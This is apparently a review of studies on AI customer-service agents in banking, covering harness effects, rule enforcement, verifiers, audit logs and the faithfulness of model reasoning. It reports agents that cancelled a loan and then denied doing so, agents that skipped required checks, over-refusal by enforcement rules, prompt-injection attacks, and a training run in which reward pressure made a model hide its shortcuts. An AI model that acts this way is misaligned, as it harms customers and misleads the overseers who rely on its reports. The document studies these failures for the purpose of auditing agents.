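Of the four models, Qwen had the lowest failure rate with a reviewer (6.4%) and the highest when it had to search for the rules (17.9%). A bank that tested Qwen in the first harness and deployed it in the second would see almost three times as many failures as it expected.

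The best and worst of five results will differ somewhat by chance. The expected gap would be about 6 points if each result came from 156 cases with independent errors, but it is smaller here because every harness was tested on the same cases. Qwen's gap was too large for chance to be a good explanation (p < 0.001), while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had no detectable difference between harnesses. The evidence that harnesses affect some models more than others is weaker. Huyut's test of this gave p = 0.07, just short of the usual 5% threshold, meaning that differences this uneven would appear about 7% of the time if each harness had the same effect on every model. The 156 cases are also variations on 39 situations, so they provide less independent evidence than 156 unrelated cases would.

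### Small averages and large exceptions

A larger experiment seems at first to contradict Huyut's. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six leading models on four sets of questions about bias, truthfulness, unnecessary refusals and *sycophancy* (telling people what they want to hear). Each model answered directly and through three *scaffolds* (harnesses). Across 60,112 scored answers, the choice of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in results, while the question set explained 15.1%.

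Two of the scaffolds, a tool loop and a team of agents, each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points. The third, *map-reduce*, lowered it by 7.3 points. It splits a question into parts, gives them to separate copies of the model and combines their answers. Many of the questions were multiple choice, and the splitting step usually dropped the options, so the copies answered a different kind of question from the one on the test. A harness that shortens a customer's case before passing it on could similarly remove the sentence about the papers arriving late.

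The averages also hide effects in opposite directions. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, a mean change of only 1 point.

A factor that explains only a small share of the variation can also matter a great deal to customers. If a bank ran half its cases through Qwen's best harness in Huyut's experiment and half through its worst, the choice of harness would explain only about 3% of the variation in whether a case went wrong. But customers whose cases went through the worst harness would experience nearly three times as many failures as the others.

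Gringras measured answers to test questions and Huyut measured actions on accounts, so neither study can confirm the other's numbers. Both found small average effects but large effects for particular models, and both recommend testing each configuration. Payzun and colleagues, who validate such systems for financial institutions, reach a similar conclusion from experience. They describe benchmarks as "sampling instruments" that help compare models but cannot establish that a particular bank's application is ready.

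Huyut's data suggest, but do not establish, that the share of violations a reviewer removes depends on the model. If so, a bank cannot measure that benefit once and rely on it after changing models, which is a reason to validate the model and harness together. The bank does not need to settle the question, because it can test the combination it intends to run, along with any backup model that takes over during an outage. Results for the model alone are still useful for drawing up a shortlist, since four models and five harnesses make twenty combinations to test.

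### Where the banking agents failed

In every harness except search, the agents handled seven of Huyut's eleven groups of rules correctly at least 93% of the time. They almost never broke rules about the order of steps, such as checking identity before disclosing a balance. Most of their failures involved dates. In cases about withdrawing from a loan, they were right only 67% to 71% of the time in every harness, and they processed 154 withdrawals that the manual did not allow. They also struggled with a rule that gives customers 13 months to report an unauthorised payment.

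Huyut tested the models with their reasoning turned off. Models that reason before they answer may count days better, but a deadline check in code would mean the model doesn't have to count them.

Searching for the rules caused a different kind of failure. Agents violated the rules in 17.1% of conversations when the search returned no relevant section, compared with 10.3% when it returned one. The long customer history raised the violation rate from 9.6% to 11.1%, even though nothing in it was relevant. Pressure raised the rate from 8.8% to 9.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

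Adding the reviewer reduced violations the most, from 9.6% to 6.4%. Over-refusals stayed about the same, at 1.6% without it and 1.4% with it, although Huyut had predicted that it would also block legitimate requests. Its main drawback was that it required about 1.8 times as much input text. The reviewer raised the share of correct decisions on unauthorised payments from 69% to 88%, but the share for loan withdrawals stayed at 67%. The reviewer was a copy of the same model, so it probably miscounted the days in the same way.

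In 26% of the 287 violations, the agent told the customer that it had not taken an action it had just taken, so the violation was not visible in the conversation. In the typical case, the late loan cancellation described earlier, the customer would believe that the loan was still in force, and a supervisor reading the transcript would see a correct refusal.

The 26% is approximate. It counts only the denials that two model judges agreed on, and the less strict judge alone would have given 41%. Huyut also labelled 100 conversations without seeing the judges' answers and mostly agreed with them. A bigger problem is that the simulated customer's second message was written in advance, so it asked for an exception whether or not the agent had refused. This may have prompted the agent to write a refusal after it had already cancelled the loan. Real customers who had just heard that their loan was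 cancelled would have no reason to ask for an exception. Whatever the true rate, anyone checking an agent's conduct has to read the action log as well as the transcript.

### Why the two studies' failure rates differ so much

Agents failed about 86% of the time in CXBench and about 10% of the time in Huyut's bank. The choice of models cannot explain the difference, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash was tested in both. It passed both checks in 13.3% of its CXBench runs and was correct in 85% to 93% of cases in Huyut's bank, depending on the harness.

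The main difference is probably how much an agent had to get right in one conversation. Huyut's scoring checks for particular forbidden actions or statements and required actions. CXBench grades a whole procedure, including notices, lookups, confirmations and restrictions on wording, and one omission fails the run. If an agent had to meet ten requirements and met each 82% of the time, it would meet all ten only 14% of the time. An agent could therefore follow most of its instructions in CXBench and still fail nearly every task.

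The agents also worked from different information. In most of Huyut's harnesses, the model was given the full manual, and the customer's messages followed a short script. In CXBench, the agent received instructions about the policy but not the complete checklist that the grader used, and it had to get some of the facts from the customer. Huyut's pass rate also covers whole cases, whereas nearly a third of all CXBench runs failed because the agent never reached the right result.

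The two studies can therefore both be right. A bank that wants to know how often its agent does something forbidden needs a measure like Huyut's. If it must also prove that the agent gave every required notice, it needs one like CXBench's, and it should expect a much worse score.

### Releasing the procedure one step at a time

One way to make an agent follow a procedure is to show it only the current step. *One Step at a Time* (Schabert and Peters, 2026) compared two ways of giving a model the same written procedure. The model either received all of it at the start or received it step by step from a server, which released each new step after the model reported what it had done on the last one. Across 15,475 runs, four open-weight models worked through business tasks such as checking a company's identity, classifying dangerous goods and detecting fraud.

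When models were given the full procedure for checking business customers, 31% to 49% of their correct answers came from runs that used fewer than half of the expected tools. Schabert and Peters describe these runs as skipping every check, but their measure also covers runs that made some of the checks. The models had presumably guessed the answer from the details of the case. This task had by far the worst results. Across twelve kinds of task, such answers made up 2.1% to 4.5% of all runs.

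Releasing one step at a time reduced that to 0.2–0.3%. The share of runs that used at least half of the expected tools rose from 76–95%, depending on the model, to 95–99%. But the share that used *every* expected tool fell for two of the four models, from 87% to 84% for GLM 5 and from 89% to 83% for Kimi K2.5. Schabert and Peters caution that the benchmark does not list exactly which tools each case needs, so neither measure is fully reliable.

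The method also cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much and lowered the accuracy of three of the four models by 2.5 to 4.7 points. In the business-customer task, DeepSeek V3.2 went from 73 correct answers out of 90 to 35. It had reached nearly all of the lost answers by a shortcut, and doing the checks did not lead it to the right answer. An auditor might prefer the 35 answers, which have evidence, to the 73, half of which have none, but more customers would get the wrong decision on their applications.

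Accuracy fell most where the procedure branched. In classifying videos, the share of answers that were correct and followed the procedure fell by an average of 21.6 points, probably because the model could not look ahead to see which branch a case belonged to. A loan withdrawal also branches, because late papers, a mortgage or a purchase with a longer return period each lead to a different rule. A server that chose the next step from the account data could handle such branches, but Schabert and Peters did not test one. They also did not measure over-refusals separately, so their study does not show how many of the new errors would turn customers away.

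### Compiling a policy into checks on tool calls

A bank can instead let the agent choose its own path and block only the actions that break a rule. Writing such checks by hand takes time, and *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) automates most of the work. It splits a policy into clauses and has a language model propose a rule for each one. A rule names the tools it applies to and a condition from a fixed list, such as "the customer has confirmed". Ordinary code then checks that the rule can work and enforces it whenever the agent calls one of those tools. The code takes its facts from the results of earlier tool calls and the customer's messages, and ignores the agent's claims.

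Without the checking step, 8 of the 14 rules for an airline and 3 of the 5 for a shop could not have worked. For example, the model turned a clause requiring the agent to authenticate the customer first into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication was complete. The rule also blocked the two tools that perform authentication, so no customer could have got past it.

A rule can also work as written and still be wrong. An agent for a telephone company had to check that a bill was overdue before it asked for payment. The model turned this into a ban on asking for payment while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the agent should ask. The developers caught the error by replaying old conversations and finding that the rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests in successful runs. A bank with conversation records could test a new rule this way before switching it on.

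The developers tested NOMOS on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, with a 26-billion-parameter model as the agent. The share of changes to customer records that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop. Each check took a few millionths of a second.

The airline's violation rate without NOMOS depends partly on how one reads the policy, which tells the agent to get the customer's explicit confirmation before making a change. The rate falls from 66.3% to 36.8% if one "yes" can cover several changes that the agent has just listed. In the developers' audit, a stronger model and the scoring code gave different results for half of the sampled changes, and this question was the largest single cause. A bank would need to settle how to interpret a rule like this before automating it.

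The airline agent also made only a third as many changes with NOMOS as without it, so some of the improvement could have come from doing less. But it completed more tasks correctly, and the share it completed without a violation rose from 32.4% to 47.6%, because many of the blocked changes would have made the result wrong. The shop agent made nearly as many changes as before, and its overall success rate was about the same.

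NOMOS blocked some legitimate requests. The airline's policy forbids passengers with basic-economy tickets from changing flights but lets them pay for a better cabin, and NOMOS blocked both. Yu and colleagues compared its decisions with a separate set of rules written by hand. Those rules also prohibited all 228 airline calls that NOMOS would have blocked, but they contained the same mistake about cabins, so the comparison could not reveal it.

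Over-refusals were more serious in a test of *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or message that the agent reads. In the simulated bank, none of the attacks succeeded with NOMOS in place, compared with 46.5% without it. NOMOS blocked payments to any account that the customer had not named or paid before, so it also refused to pay a bill whose account number appeared only on the bill. When no one was attacking, success on ordinary banking tasks was 8 points lower with NOMOS, although with so few tasks this could be chance. In one of the other simulated workplaces, success was 76 points lower because the agent's normal work was mostly acting on information it had just read.

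### A second model that reads the conversation

*PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) found that 29 of the 43 requirements in τ²-bench's airline policy depend on the conversation or on earlier lookups. For example, a request to book a flight does not show whether the passenger agreed to the price. NOMOS covers some of these cases by recording the customer's confirmations. *PolicyGuard* instead has a second model read the whole conversation before each action that would change a record. The second model compares the action with the policy and a checklist, then either allows it or blocks it and sends the agent an explanation of what is missing.

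The researchers used the same model as agent and verifier, and ran each of the 50 airline tasks four times. The share of tasks that the agent completed successfully all four times rose from 46% to 58% with GPT 5.4, from 72% to 78% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 48% to 60% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The pooled results for the three models are good evidence of an improvement, but the gains for some individual models could be due to chance.

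Nearly all of the gain came from tasks in which the agent should refuse. With the verifier, every model handled all 24 of these correctly in all four runs. The other 26 tasks required the agent to make a change for the customer. The number of these completed in all four runs stayed at 5 for GPT 5.4 and 6 for Gemini, and rose from 13 to 15 for Sonnet. The verifier therefore did not make the agents less helpful overall, but GPT 5.4 and Gemini still failed most of these 26 tasks at least once in four runs.

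The verifier blocked between 37% and 58% of attempted changes, depending on the model. After many of these blocks, the agent could supply the missing step and try again. This added an average of two to four messages to conversations in which the customer was entitled to the change. The checklist seems to matter, because when GPT 5.4 checked actions against the policy text alone, the number of permitted tasks it completed every time fell from 5 to 2. When the researchers also removed the conversation from that version's input, the agent completed none of the permitted tasks in 104 runs.

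Using a separate call to the model for the checking also helped. GPT 5.4 succeeded every time on 58% of tasks with the verifier, compared with 50% when it reviewed its own proposed action using the same policy and checklist. The difference is four tasks, so it needs confirmation. Huyut's result is consistent with it, since the reviewer there was also a separate call to the agent's own model.

Other results are less encouraging. The verifier raised the number of reliably solved tasks by only one out of 114 in each of τ²-bench's shop and telephone-company domains. When customers falsely claimed that a supervisor had approved their request, the number of refusal tasks that the agent handled correctly every time fell from 24 to 21. The verifier also checks only actions, so nothing stops the agent from telling a customer it will issue a refund and then not issuing it.

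NOMOS compared its compiled rules with its own version of such a verifier on the airline tasks. The success rates were too close to show which was better. The verifier made 347 extra model calls over 250 conversations, and conversations took 37 seconds on average instead of 21. A verifier using a smaller model, which a company could run on its own machines, did significantly worse than the rules. This was a test by a competitor, but the trade-off is plausible. Compiled rules are fast and predictable but cover only what someone has managed to express as a condition, while a verifier can interpret the conversation but may misread it. A bank could use both, with code for dates and limits and a verifier for questions such as whether the customer understood what they were agreeing to.

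### What simulated customers and invented rules can establish

None of these experiments involved real customers, and the simulated customers' behavior sometimes affected the results. In the prompt-injection test, each customer gives one instruction and never replies. The first version of the NOMOS banking policy required a separate confirmation, which these customers could not give, so the developers rewrote the rule. CXBench's simulated customer confirms a draft if its details are correct, but a real customer might approve a wrong amount without reading it, or leave after the third notice.

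The rulebooks have similar limits. Several of Huyut's rules are stricter than the laws they are based on, so an agent could break the manual without breaking the law. The answers researchers use to grade agents can also be wrong. Schabert and Peters excluded a warehouse task because its barcode tool contradicted the official answers in 41% of cases. Before they found the fault, agents that had read the whole procedure scored 57% and agents that followed it step by step scored 45%. The first group scored higher because they ignored the faulty tool, which meant not following the procedure.

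Overall failure rates are the least useful results for a bank, because they depend heavily on how hard the designers made the tasks. In Huyut's first pilot, the manual had eleven sections and customers gave the number of days since signing. Every harness scored at least 97%. Huyut then lengthened the manual, replaced the day counts with calendar dates, combined some requests and added a second message from the customer. In the main experiment, each harness averaged between 87% and 92%. A bank cannot tell from either set of figures how often its own agent will fail, because its mix of requests will differ from both. Failure rates also depend on the model, and none of these experiments used the strongest models available in late 2026 as the agent.

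Comparisons are more trustworthy. When an agent faces the same cases with and without a reviewer, any oddity in the customers or the rules affects both runs, so the difference is good evidence that the reviewer caused the improvement on those cases. Simulations can also establish that a failure is possible. A single conversation in which an agent cancels a loan and then denies having done so proves that a transcript is not enough to show what the agent did.

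A bank can make such experiments more relevant by using its own manual and tools, and requests modelled on its own records. It would first have to settle questions that its staff now answer case by case, such as whether one "yes" covers two changes.

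## Records that let someone reconstruct what happened

Researchers can catch an agent skipping a step or denying something it did because they record everything in their experiments. A bank has to decide which records to keep, usually before it knows which conversations will matter.

In the earlier example, a borrower signed on 3 March, received the papers on 6 March and so could withdraw until 20 March. The bank's assistant refused the withdrawal on 18 March. In September, after six months of interest, the borrower complained.

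The bank has to find out why the assistant refused, because each explanation needs a different remedy. The database may have no field for the day the papers arrived. The manual may leave out the exception for late papers, or the search may have missed that section. The model may have had the right information and miscounted the days, or a programmer may have written a deadline check that always counts from the day of signing. The refusal would read the same in all five cases. But if the fault is in the database, the manual or the code, it probably affected every customer whose papers came late, and the bank owes all of them a correction.

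### From questions to log fields

An investigator has six questions to answer, and each one requires particular fields in the log.

| Question | What the bank has to record |
|---|---|
| Which configuration was live? | An identifier for the configuration, with the model version, instructions, documents, tool definitions, settings and checks stored under it, and the group of customers who received it |
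| What did the agent see? | The complete text sent to the model before each call, including retrieved passages and tool results |
| What did it do? | Every tool call with its details, result and time, including blocked attempts and retries |
| What did it say? | The messages as the customer received them, including any that the harness added |
| Which rule applied? | The policy document, its version and effective dates, and the facts and outcome of each check |
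| Who had approved it? | The person or role, the reason, the scope, any conditions and the date |

The agent's input is probably the easiest of these records to lose, because the harness assembles it afresh for every call. *TRACE*, a research tool described in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), saves the complete text before each call, the request sent to the provider, every tool definition and every change to the agent's memory. A researcher can then inspect what the model received instead of guessing from its answer. TRACE also saves both the model name the researcher requested and the one the provider reported, although neither proves which model ran. *NovaFabric* (2026), a design for an agent's "black-box recorder", likewise aims to capture network traffic, which may include more than the agent's software logs by default.

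Without tool records, an investigator can miss most of what went wrong. *BTS-AgentBench* (2026), a benchmark built from telemetry logs, examined 216 failed runs. In 123 of them (56.9%), the final answer passed its check. Comparing the answers with the tool records revealed at least one further failure in 202 runs (93.5%). An investigator with only a transcript is in much the same position as a checker with only the final answer, and the transcript may also contain the agent's false denials of what it did.

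The volume of data is manageable. A call with 10,000 tokens of input is roughly 40 kilobytes of text, so a million conversations with ten calls each would take about 400 gigabytes. Much of that is repeated copies of the same instructions and manual, which the bank could store once and refer to by version.

### Tying every record to one case

A bank can have all of these records and still be unable to use them. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes a group of agents that checked the identity of consumer credit applicants. The system logged its tool calls well enough for engineers to fix faults, but the log entries did not include the lender's case numbers, so an auditor who started from one applicant's case could not reliably find the lookups and policy checks behind the outcome.

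The lender made the case number compulsory on every tool call. After that, its internal auditors could rebuild the whole chain of calls from the number alone. The tools did not originally accept a case number, so engineers had to change and retest each one. The lender also began to record the identifier and version of every policy document the agents retrieved, and when they retrieved it. In the loan complaint, those fields would show whether the assistant had a version of the manual that included the exception. The lender's records are confidential, so outsiders cannot check this account.

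Guda and colleagues also describe a procedure for ensuring that a record is complete. The harness writes one entry before a tool runs and another afterwards, so if it crashes during a call, the log still shows that the call began. Entries in each case are numbered consecutively, so a missing entry leaves a gap. Before a decision takes effect, a program checks that the record has no gaps and contains the policy, the tool calls and the decision. If anything is missing, the case goes to a person.

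Guda and colleagues prove that this check passes exactly when the case satisfies their five controls, but the proof depends on several assumptions, the most fragile being that every tool call goes through the software that logs it. If a script contacts the loan system directly, it creates no entry and leaves no gap in the record, so the program may certify the record as complete. They call this the main way the guarantee fails in practice. The proof also applies only to the record, so a wrong refusal can still have a complete record.

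### Recording changes and approvals

An investigator can use a case number to find a conversation, but not to find out who changed the assistant's instructions a week earlier. The audit trail designed by Ojewale and colleagues records such changes. Small programs called *emitters* attach to the software that engineers already use and record an event whenever someone trains or deploys a model, changes which customers receive it, or edits a prompt template. Every event has the same core fields: the time, the system, the person or program responsible, the type of event, identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, and a space for details.

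Human decisions go into the same trail. An *approval* authorises something, such as a new model version. A *risk waiver* permits a departure from a normal control for a limited time or purpose. In an *attestation*, someone vouches for a statement, such as that the evaluation was complete. Each has an owner, a reason, a scope and references to supporting documents. In the loan case, an investigator could list every earlier event with the same deployment identifier as the conversation. The list might show that an employee shortened the manual on 11 March and dropped the exception, under a waiver that covered only changes of tone.

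The same structure suits other institutions. Ojewale and colleagues imagine a hospital assistant that drafts notes after patient visits, and several of the notes turn out to lack follow-up for abnormal test results. Investigators also need to know how often clinicians accepted drafts with hardly any edits, because requiring clinicians to review each note achieves little if they never change anything.

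The model's provider may hold part of the evidence and may not want to share its logs. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that the provider publish a signed reference to its own record with a few non-sensitive fields, such as the model version. An auditor could then confirm that the two audit trails fit together without reading the provider's data.

Ojewale and colleagues built an open-source library to demonstrate the design. It attaches to a training script with a line or two of code and prompts staff for the details of an approval. They describe the extra computation as modest but did not measure it, and they did not use the library to investigate a real complaint. Its component for live services stores a hash of each request and response, which is a short code computed from the text, and an optional preview. A bank that kept only the hashes could not read what its agent received. Ojewale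 and colleagues also acknowledge that a trail shows the order of events, not their causes. If wrong refusals began a week after an edit, staff would have an obvious reason to suspect the edit, but someone would still have to examine what the model received.

### Five conditions for an audit

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, point out that this trail records the life of a model but not the tool calls, retries and handovers inside a conversation. Their framework derives one condition from each part of the verdict an auditor wants to reach: the action, its context, whether the action complied, who or what was responsible, and how far the evidence can be trusted.

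| Condition | How they measure it | How it could fail in the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | Share of relevant actions in the record, and share of the required fields for each | The log lists an account lookup but not the dates it returned |
| Lifecycle coverage | Share of the run's phases in the record | The log omits a first attempt that a check blocked |
| Policy checkability | Share of rules that a program can decide from the record | The log has the signing date but not the arrival date |
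| Responsibility attribution | Share of actions with a complete chain from request to effect | The log names the tool but not the agent that delegated the task |
| Evidence integrity | Four levels, from no protection to digital signatures | An employee can edit an entry without leaving a trace |

Checking an agent's actions against a policy rule can have three outcomes: the agent complied, it violated the rule, or nobody can tell. The third occurs when the rule depends on a field that is missing from every entry that could have supplied it, however many other entries the log contains. The withdrawal rule, for example, depends on the signing date, the arrival date, the date of the request and the action taken. If the log lacks arrival dates, nobody can tell whether the agent complied in any case where the papers might have come late.

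Nian and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a deep result, but a bank can use it before launch. For each rule in the manual, staff can write down the facts needed to decide whether the agent followed it, then check that the log captures them. The rule cards in CXBench, which list the evidence that would prove an agent performed a duty, are close to such a list. The framework covers only rules that a program can check, so people still have to judge whether a friendly message misled a customer.

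The framework also sets no pass marks, so each institution must decide for itself whether a log that captures 95% of actions is good enough. The answer surely differs between explaining a product and cancelling a loan.

### What the tests measured

Nian and colleagues support their framework with three sets of results, all from tools that they developed themselves.

A scan of six open-source agent projects found 617 security problems, 269 of them critical. Almost two thirds involved tools that accept unchecked input from the model. Nian and colleagues use these findings only as indirect evidence that the projects would also be hard to audit. The six include coding agents and research software, so the results are weak evidence about the systems banks run.

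*Aegis*, a program that sits between the model and its tools, checks each call and writes a signed record of it. Over 1,000 calls, this added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls were delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. A model usually takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so a customer would not notice the difference. Aegis also wrongly flagged 1.2% of harmless calls. If an agent makes five calls in a conversation, about 6% of conversations would have at least one false alarm. A bank could avoid this problem by recording calls without blocking any.

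The third test measures what an auditor can recover when the logs are gone. The method hides faint statistical signals in the wording as several agents write a document together. An auditor with the key can later work out which agent wrote which part, and was right for 82% to 87% of tokens. In a test that removed every agent's identity from the text, attribution to individual agents succeeded only 21.5% to 24.5% of the time. The method can recover authorship, but not which tools ran or whether the agent followed a rule. The institution also has to add the signals while the model is writing, which customers of a hosted model usually cannot do.

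Nobody has yet tested the whole process. Nian and colleagues did not measure all five conditions on one deployed agent, or plant violations in a live system to see whether an auditor could identify them from the log. Their overhead figure is good evidence that recording tool calls is feasible for a bank, but there is no comparable evidence on how complete such records are in practice.

### What a hash chain can and cannot expose

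An audit record is weak evidence if the people it might embarrass can edit it. Nian and colleagues found that only two of the approaches they reviewed offered any protection against such editing. One was Ojewale's, which uses a *hash chain*.

A *hash function* turns any text into a number of fixed length. Ojewale and colleagues use SHA-256. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash. In a chain, each entry's hash is computed from the entry's content and the previous entry's hash.

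A toy version is simple enough to calculate by hand. Each hash is the last two digits of (7 × the previous hash + the number in the entry), with a starting value of 50. The first entry gives 7 × 50 + 6 = 356, so its hash is 56. Suppose an employee then changes the arrival date from 6 March to 3 March to make the refusal look correct.

| Entry | Original hash | Hash recomputed after the change |
|---|---|---|
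| 1. Lookup: papers arrived on 6 March | 56 | 53 |
| 2. Manual: customers may withdraw within 14 days | 06 | 85 |
| 3. Reply: the period ended on 17 March | 59 | 12 |

If the employee edits only the date, an auditor who recomputes the first hash gets 53 where the log has 56. If the employee also replaces 56 with 53, the second hash no longer matches, because 7 × 53 + 14 ends in 85 and the log has 06. To hide the change, the employee has to rewrite every later hash.

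Someone with full control of the file can do that, because 53, 85, 12 is also a valid chain. The bank can detect the forgery only if there is a copy of the original final hash, 59, that the employee cannot reach. It can arrange this by regularly sending the latest hash to an outside timestamping service, an option that Ojewale and colleagues mention. They also write that recomputing the chain reveals whether someone has cut it short, but without an outside copy it does not reveal deletions from the end, since the first two entries still fit together after the third is deleted. Digital signatures make forgery harder, but an employee who controls the signing key can sign the altered version.

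Some faults never break the chain. If the harness never logged the account lookup, the remaining entries still fit together. If a software error originally recorded the date as "3 March", the chain preserves that false date. To find such faults, the bank has to compare the log with records that the agent's software does not write. For example, it can compare the number of cancellations in the loan database with the number in the action log. A difference means that some actions never reached the log. The postal service's delivery record may be the best evidence of the arrival date.

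### Replaying a run and reconstructing it

*Reconstructing* a run means assembling its stored inputs, outputs and tool results in order and working out from them what happened. People often confuse this with *replaying* the run, which means executing the agent again. A bank that expects to replay old conversations may fail to keep the records it needs to reconstruct them.

*Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) describes two kinds of replay. In a *live rerun*, the agent calls its real tools again. This would be useless for the September complaint, because the harness would supply today's date and the agent would correctly refuse a loan that is six months old. In a *controlled replay*, the bank sets the date to 18 March and gives the agent the tool results logged that day. But the agent may look up something it did not look up the first time. The log holds no result for that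 call, so the bank needs a rule for such cases or a copy of the database as it stood in March.

The model, instructions, tool definitions and settings must also be the same. Khatchadourian recommends saving both the settings the developer requested and those the software actually sent. Even then, a hosted model may not produce the same output again. According to *Pollard* (2026), a design for controlling and replaying agents, others can use the stored records to audit every total it reports, but a rerun on a hosted model is a new random experiment, not an exact replay.

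Such a rerun can still show how often that configuration refuses. If the model refuses in 97 of 100 replays, other customers with late papers were probably refused too. If it refuses in 3 of 100, this customer's refusal was a rare outcome. But the bank can establish what the agent did on 18 March only from its records.

Mandl and colleagues describe a *run artifact* that contains the starting state, the steps the agent took, the results of the checks, the final accepted state, the configuration and the conditions the result had to meet. An auditor should be able to use this record to explain, without running the model again, why the bank accepted a result. They have not tested this on real cases.

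Once a provider shuts down a hosted model, the bank can no longer rerun it. The bank can still reconstruct what happened if it kept its own copy of the records. It can also do a partial replay by passing the model's stored outputs through a saved copy of the harness. This would reveal, for instance, that the deadline check counted from the wrong day. The bank can also give the stored input to a newer model, but the answer would be evidence about the newer model.

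Once the old model is shut down, the bank can no longer test whether the agent would have accepted the withdrawal if the lookup had returned the arrival date. It can measure how often the agent refused customers in that position only by counting similar conversations in its logs. If a dispute is already open when the provider announces a shutdown, the bank should run these tests before the model is shut down and keep the results. An institution that runs an open-weight model can avoid the problem by keeping the model's files.

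### The model's written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the log may contain it. For the refused customer, it might read "signed on 3 March, today is 18 March, 15 days, too late". This written reasoning may not be what caused the refusal.

To test whether a model's reasoning is *faithful*, meaning that it reflects what influenced the answer, researchers ask a question twice, the second time adding a hint that some authority favours a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint influenced it, and the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. According to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), a 2025 study found that reasoning models mentioned using the hints in only 1% to 20% of cases. A 2026 study of 12 open-weight models found that between 39.7% and 89.9% of their reasoning was faithful,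 and that a model's training method predicted faithfulness better than its size did.

A bank cannot apply one of these percentages to its own agent. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites evidence that faithfulness depends on the combination of model, task and form of reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work that helps explain this variation. Reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer, but a model can also keep writing reasons long after its answer is fixed. A long date calculation is perhaps closer to the first case, and rejecting an obviously hopeless request closer to the second.

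Several tests can show whether the reasoning matters in a particular case. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes four from earlier research. Testers ask for the answer without reasoning, insert a mistake into the reasoning, reword it, or replace it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same when the reasoning is absent, wrong or meaningless, the model probably did not depend on it. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, uses a more direct test that changes the factor given as decisive in the reasoning. In the loan case, the bank would move the signing date forward by five days and run the request again. If the agent still refused, the 15 days were not the real reason. All these tests need a working copy of the model, so they too become impossible once a hosted model is no longer available.

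Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, not part of any product, in which the model's reasoning affected its reward. The model was learning to take shortcuts that earned a good score without doing the task properly. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning no longer affected the reward, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that letting the reasoning affect the reward caused the change.

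If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, those the model did not mention roughly quadrupled, while those it mentioned fell by only about a tenth. The pressure would then have hidden much of the behaviour while removing very little of it. A bank that buys a model may not know whether the provider trained it this way. The bank could also create the same pressure itself by retraining a model and marking down any reasoning that mentioned breaking a rule.

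Even after that training, the model's written reasoning still mentioned almost two thirds of its shortcuts, so such reasoning is worth keeping as a source of leads, although it cannot clear the agent of a fault. If the reasoning before a late cancellation refers to the bank's sales targets, an investigator can test whether those targets influenced the agent. If it mentions only dates, the customer's tone, name or history may still have influenced the agent.

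This matters most where the law requires reasons. Guda and colleagues note that Regulation B requires a lender's stated reasons for refusing credit to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered". A lender that copied a model's reasoning into its letters could not be sure of meeting that standard. It could be more confident if ordinary code or a documented scoring model made the decision and recorded the factors it used.

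### Full logs and data protection

A log detailed enough to answer all six questions also contains a great deal about the customer. People tell a bank's assistant that they are ill, divorcing or out of work. The text sent to the model may also include account details the customer never mentioned. The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, allows an institution to keep only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and only for as long as it needs them. Nian and colleagues accept that detailed audit records can conflict with these principles. They list possible remedies, such as redaction and restricted access, but do not establish which leave enough evidence for an audit.

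Versions of the manual, tool definitions and approvals contain staff names but hardly any customer data, so a bank can usually justify keeping them for years. It is harder to decide how long to keep records of what the agent saw, did and said. Some laws set a minimum period for keeping certain communications. After that period, the bank has to weigh the chance of a late complaint against the customer's privacy.

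Ojewale and colleagues recommend that the main trail contain mostly metadata, hashes and redacted summaries, with pointers to fuller logs that fewer people can open. They also recommend recording who looked at the evidence. These measures limit casual snooping, but someone still has to keep the fuller logs. The bank cannot recover a message from its hash. Once it has deleted the text, it can only use the hash to check a copy that someone else kept, such as the customer's, and the check fails if even one character has changed.

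A hash can also reveal the data it is supposed to hide. A century has only about 36,500 possible birth dates, so anyone with a plain hash of one can hash them all and look for the match. The usual defence is to add a long random value, called a *salt*, to the data before hashing, and to store the salt separately.

Removing an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain. To delete a customer's data without doing this, the bank can keep the data outside the chain and put only a salted hash inside. When it has to delete the data, it deletes the salt as well. The chain stays intact and still proves that an entry existed at that point, but no longer reveals what the entry contained.

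Guda and colleagues reduced personal data much earlier, before any text reached the model. The lender's software extracted the few fields that the check required and replaced personal details with codes. The key to the codes stayed in a separate, controlled system. A record of what the model received therefore contained little that could identify anyone, but an investigator with access to the key could still link it to a person. However, the model could not handle cases that depended on other information, so these went to staff.

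A conversational agent cannot go as far, because it has to read what customers write. Redacting the log afterwards is also risky, because the software has to predict what will matter months later. Suppose the customer wrote on 18 March, between remarks about a divorce and a new flat, that the contract "only turned up on the Friday". Redaction of personal remarks could easily remove that sentence too, and it may be the only evidence that the customer told the agent about the late papers.

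## Measurements of hosted models over time

A bank can log the model name that its provider reported, but seeing the same name in January and March does not prove that the model was the same. Outsiders can look for changes by repeatedly sending a hosted model the same requests and comparing the results.

### The 2023 ChatGPT study

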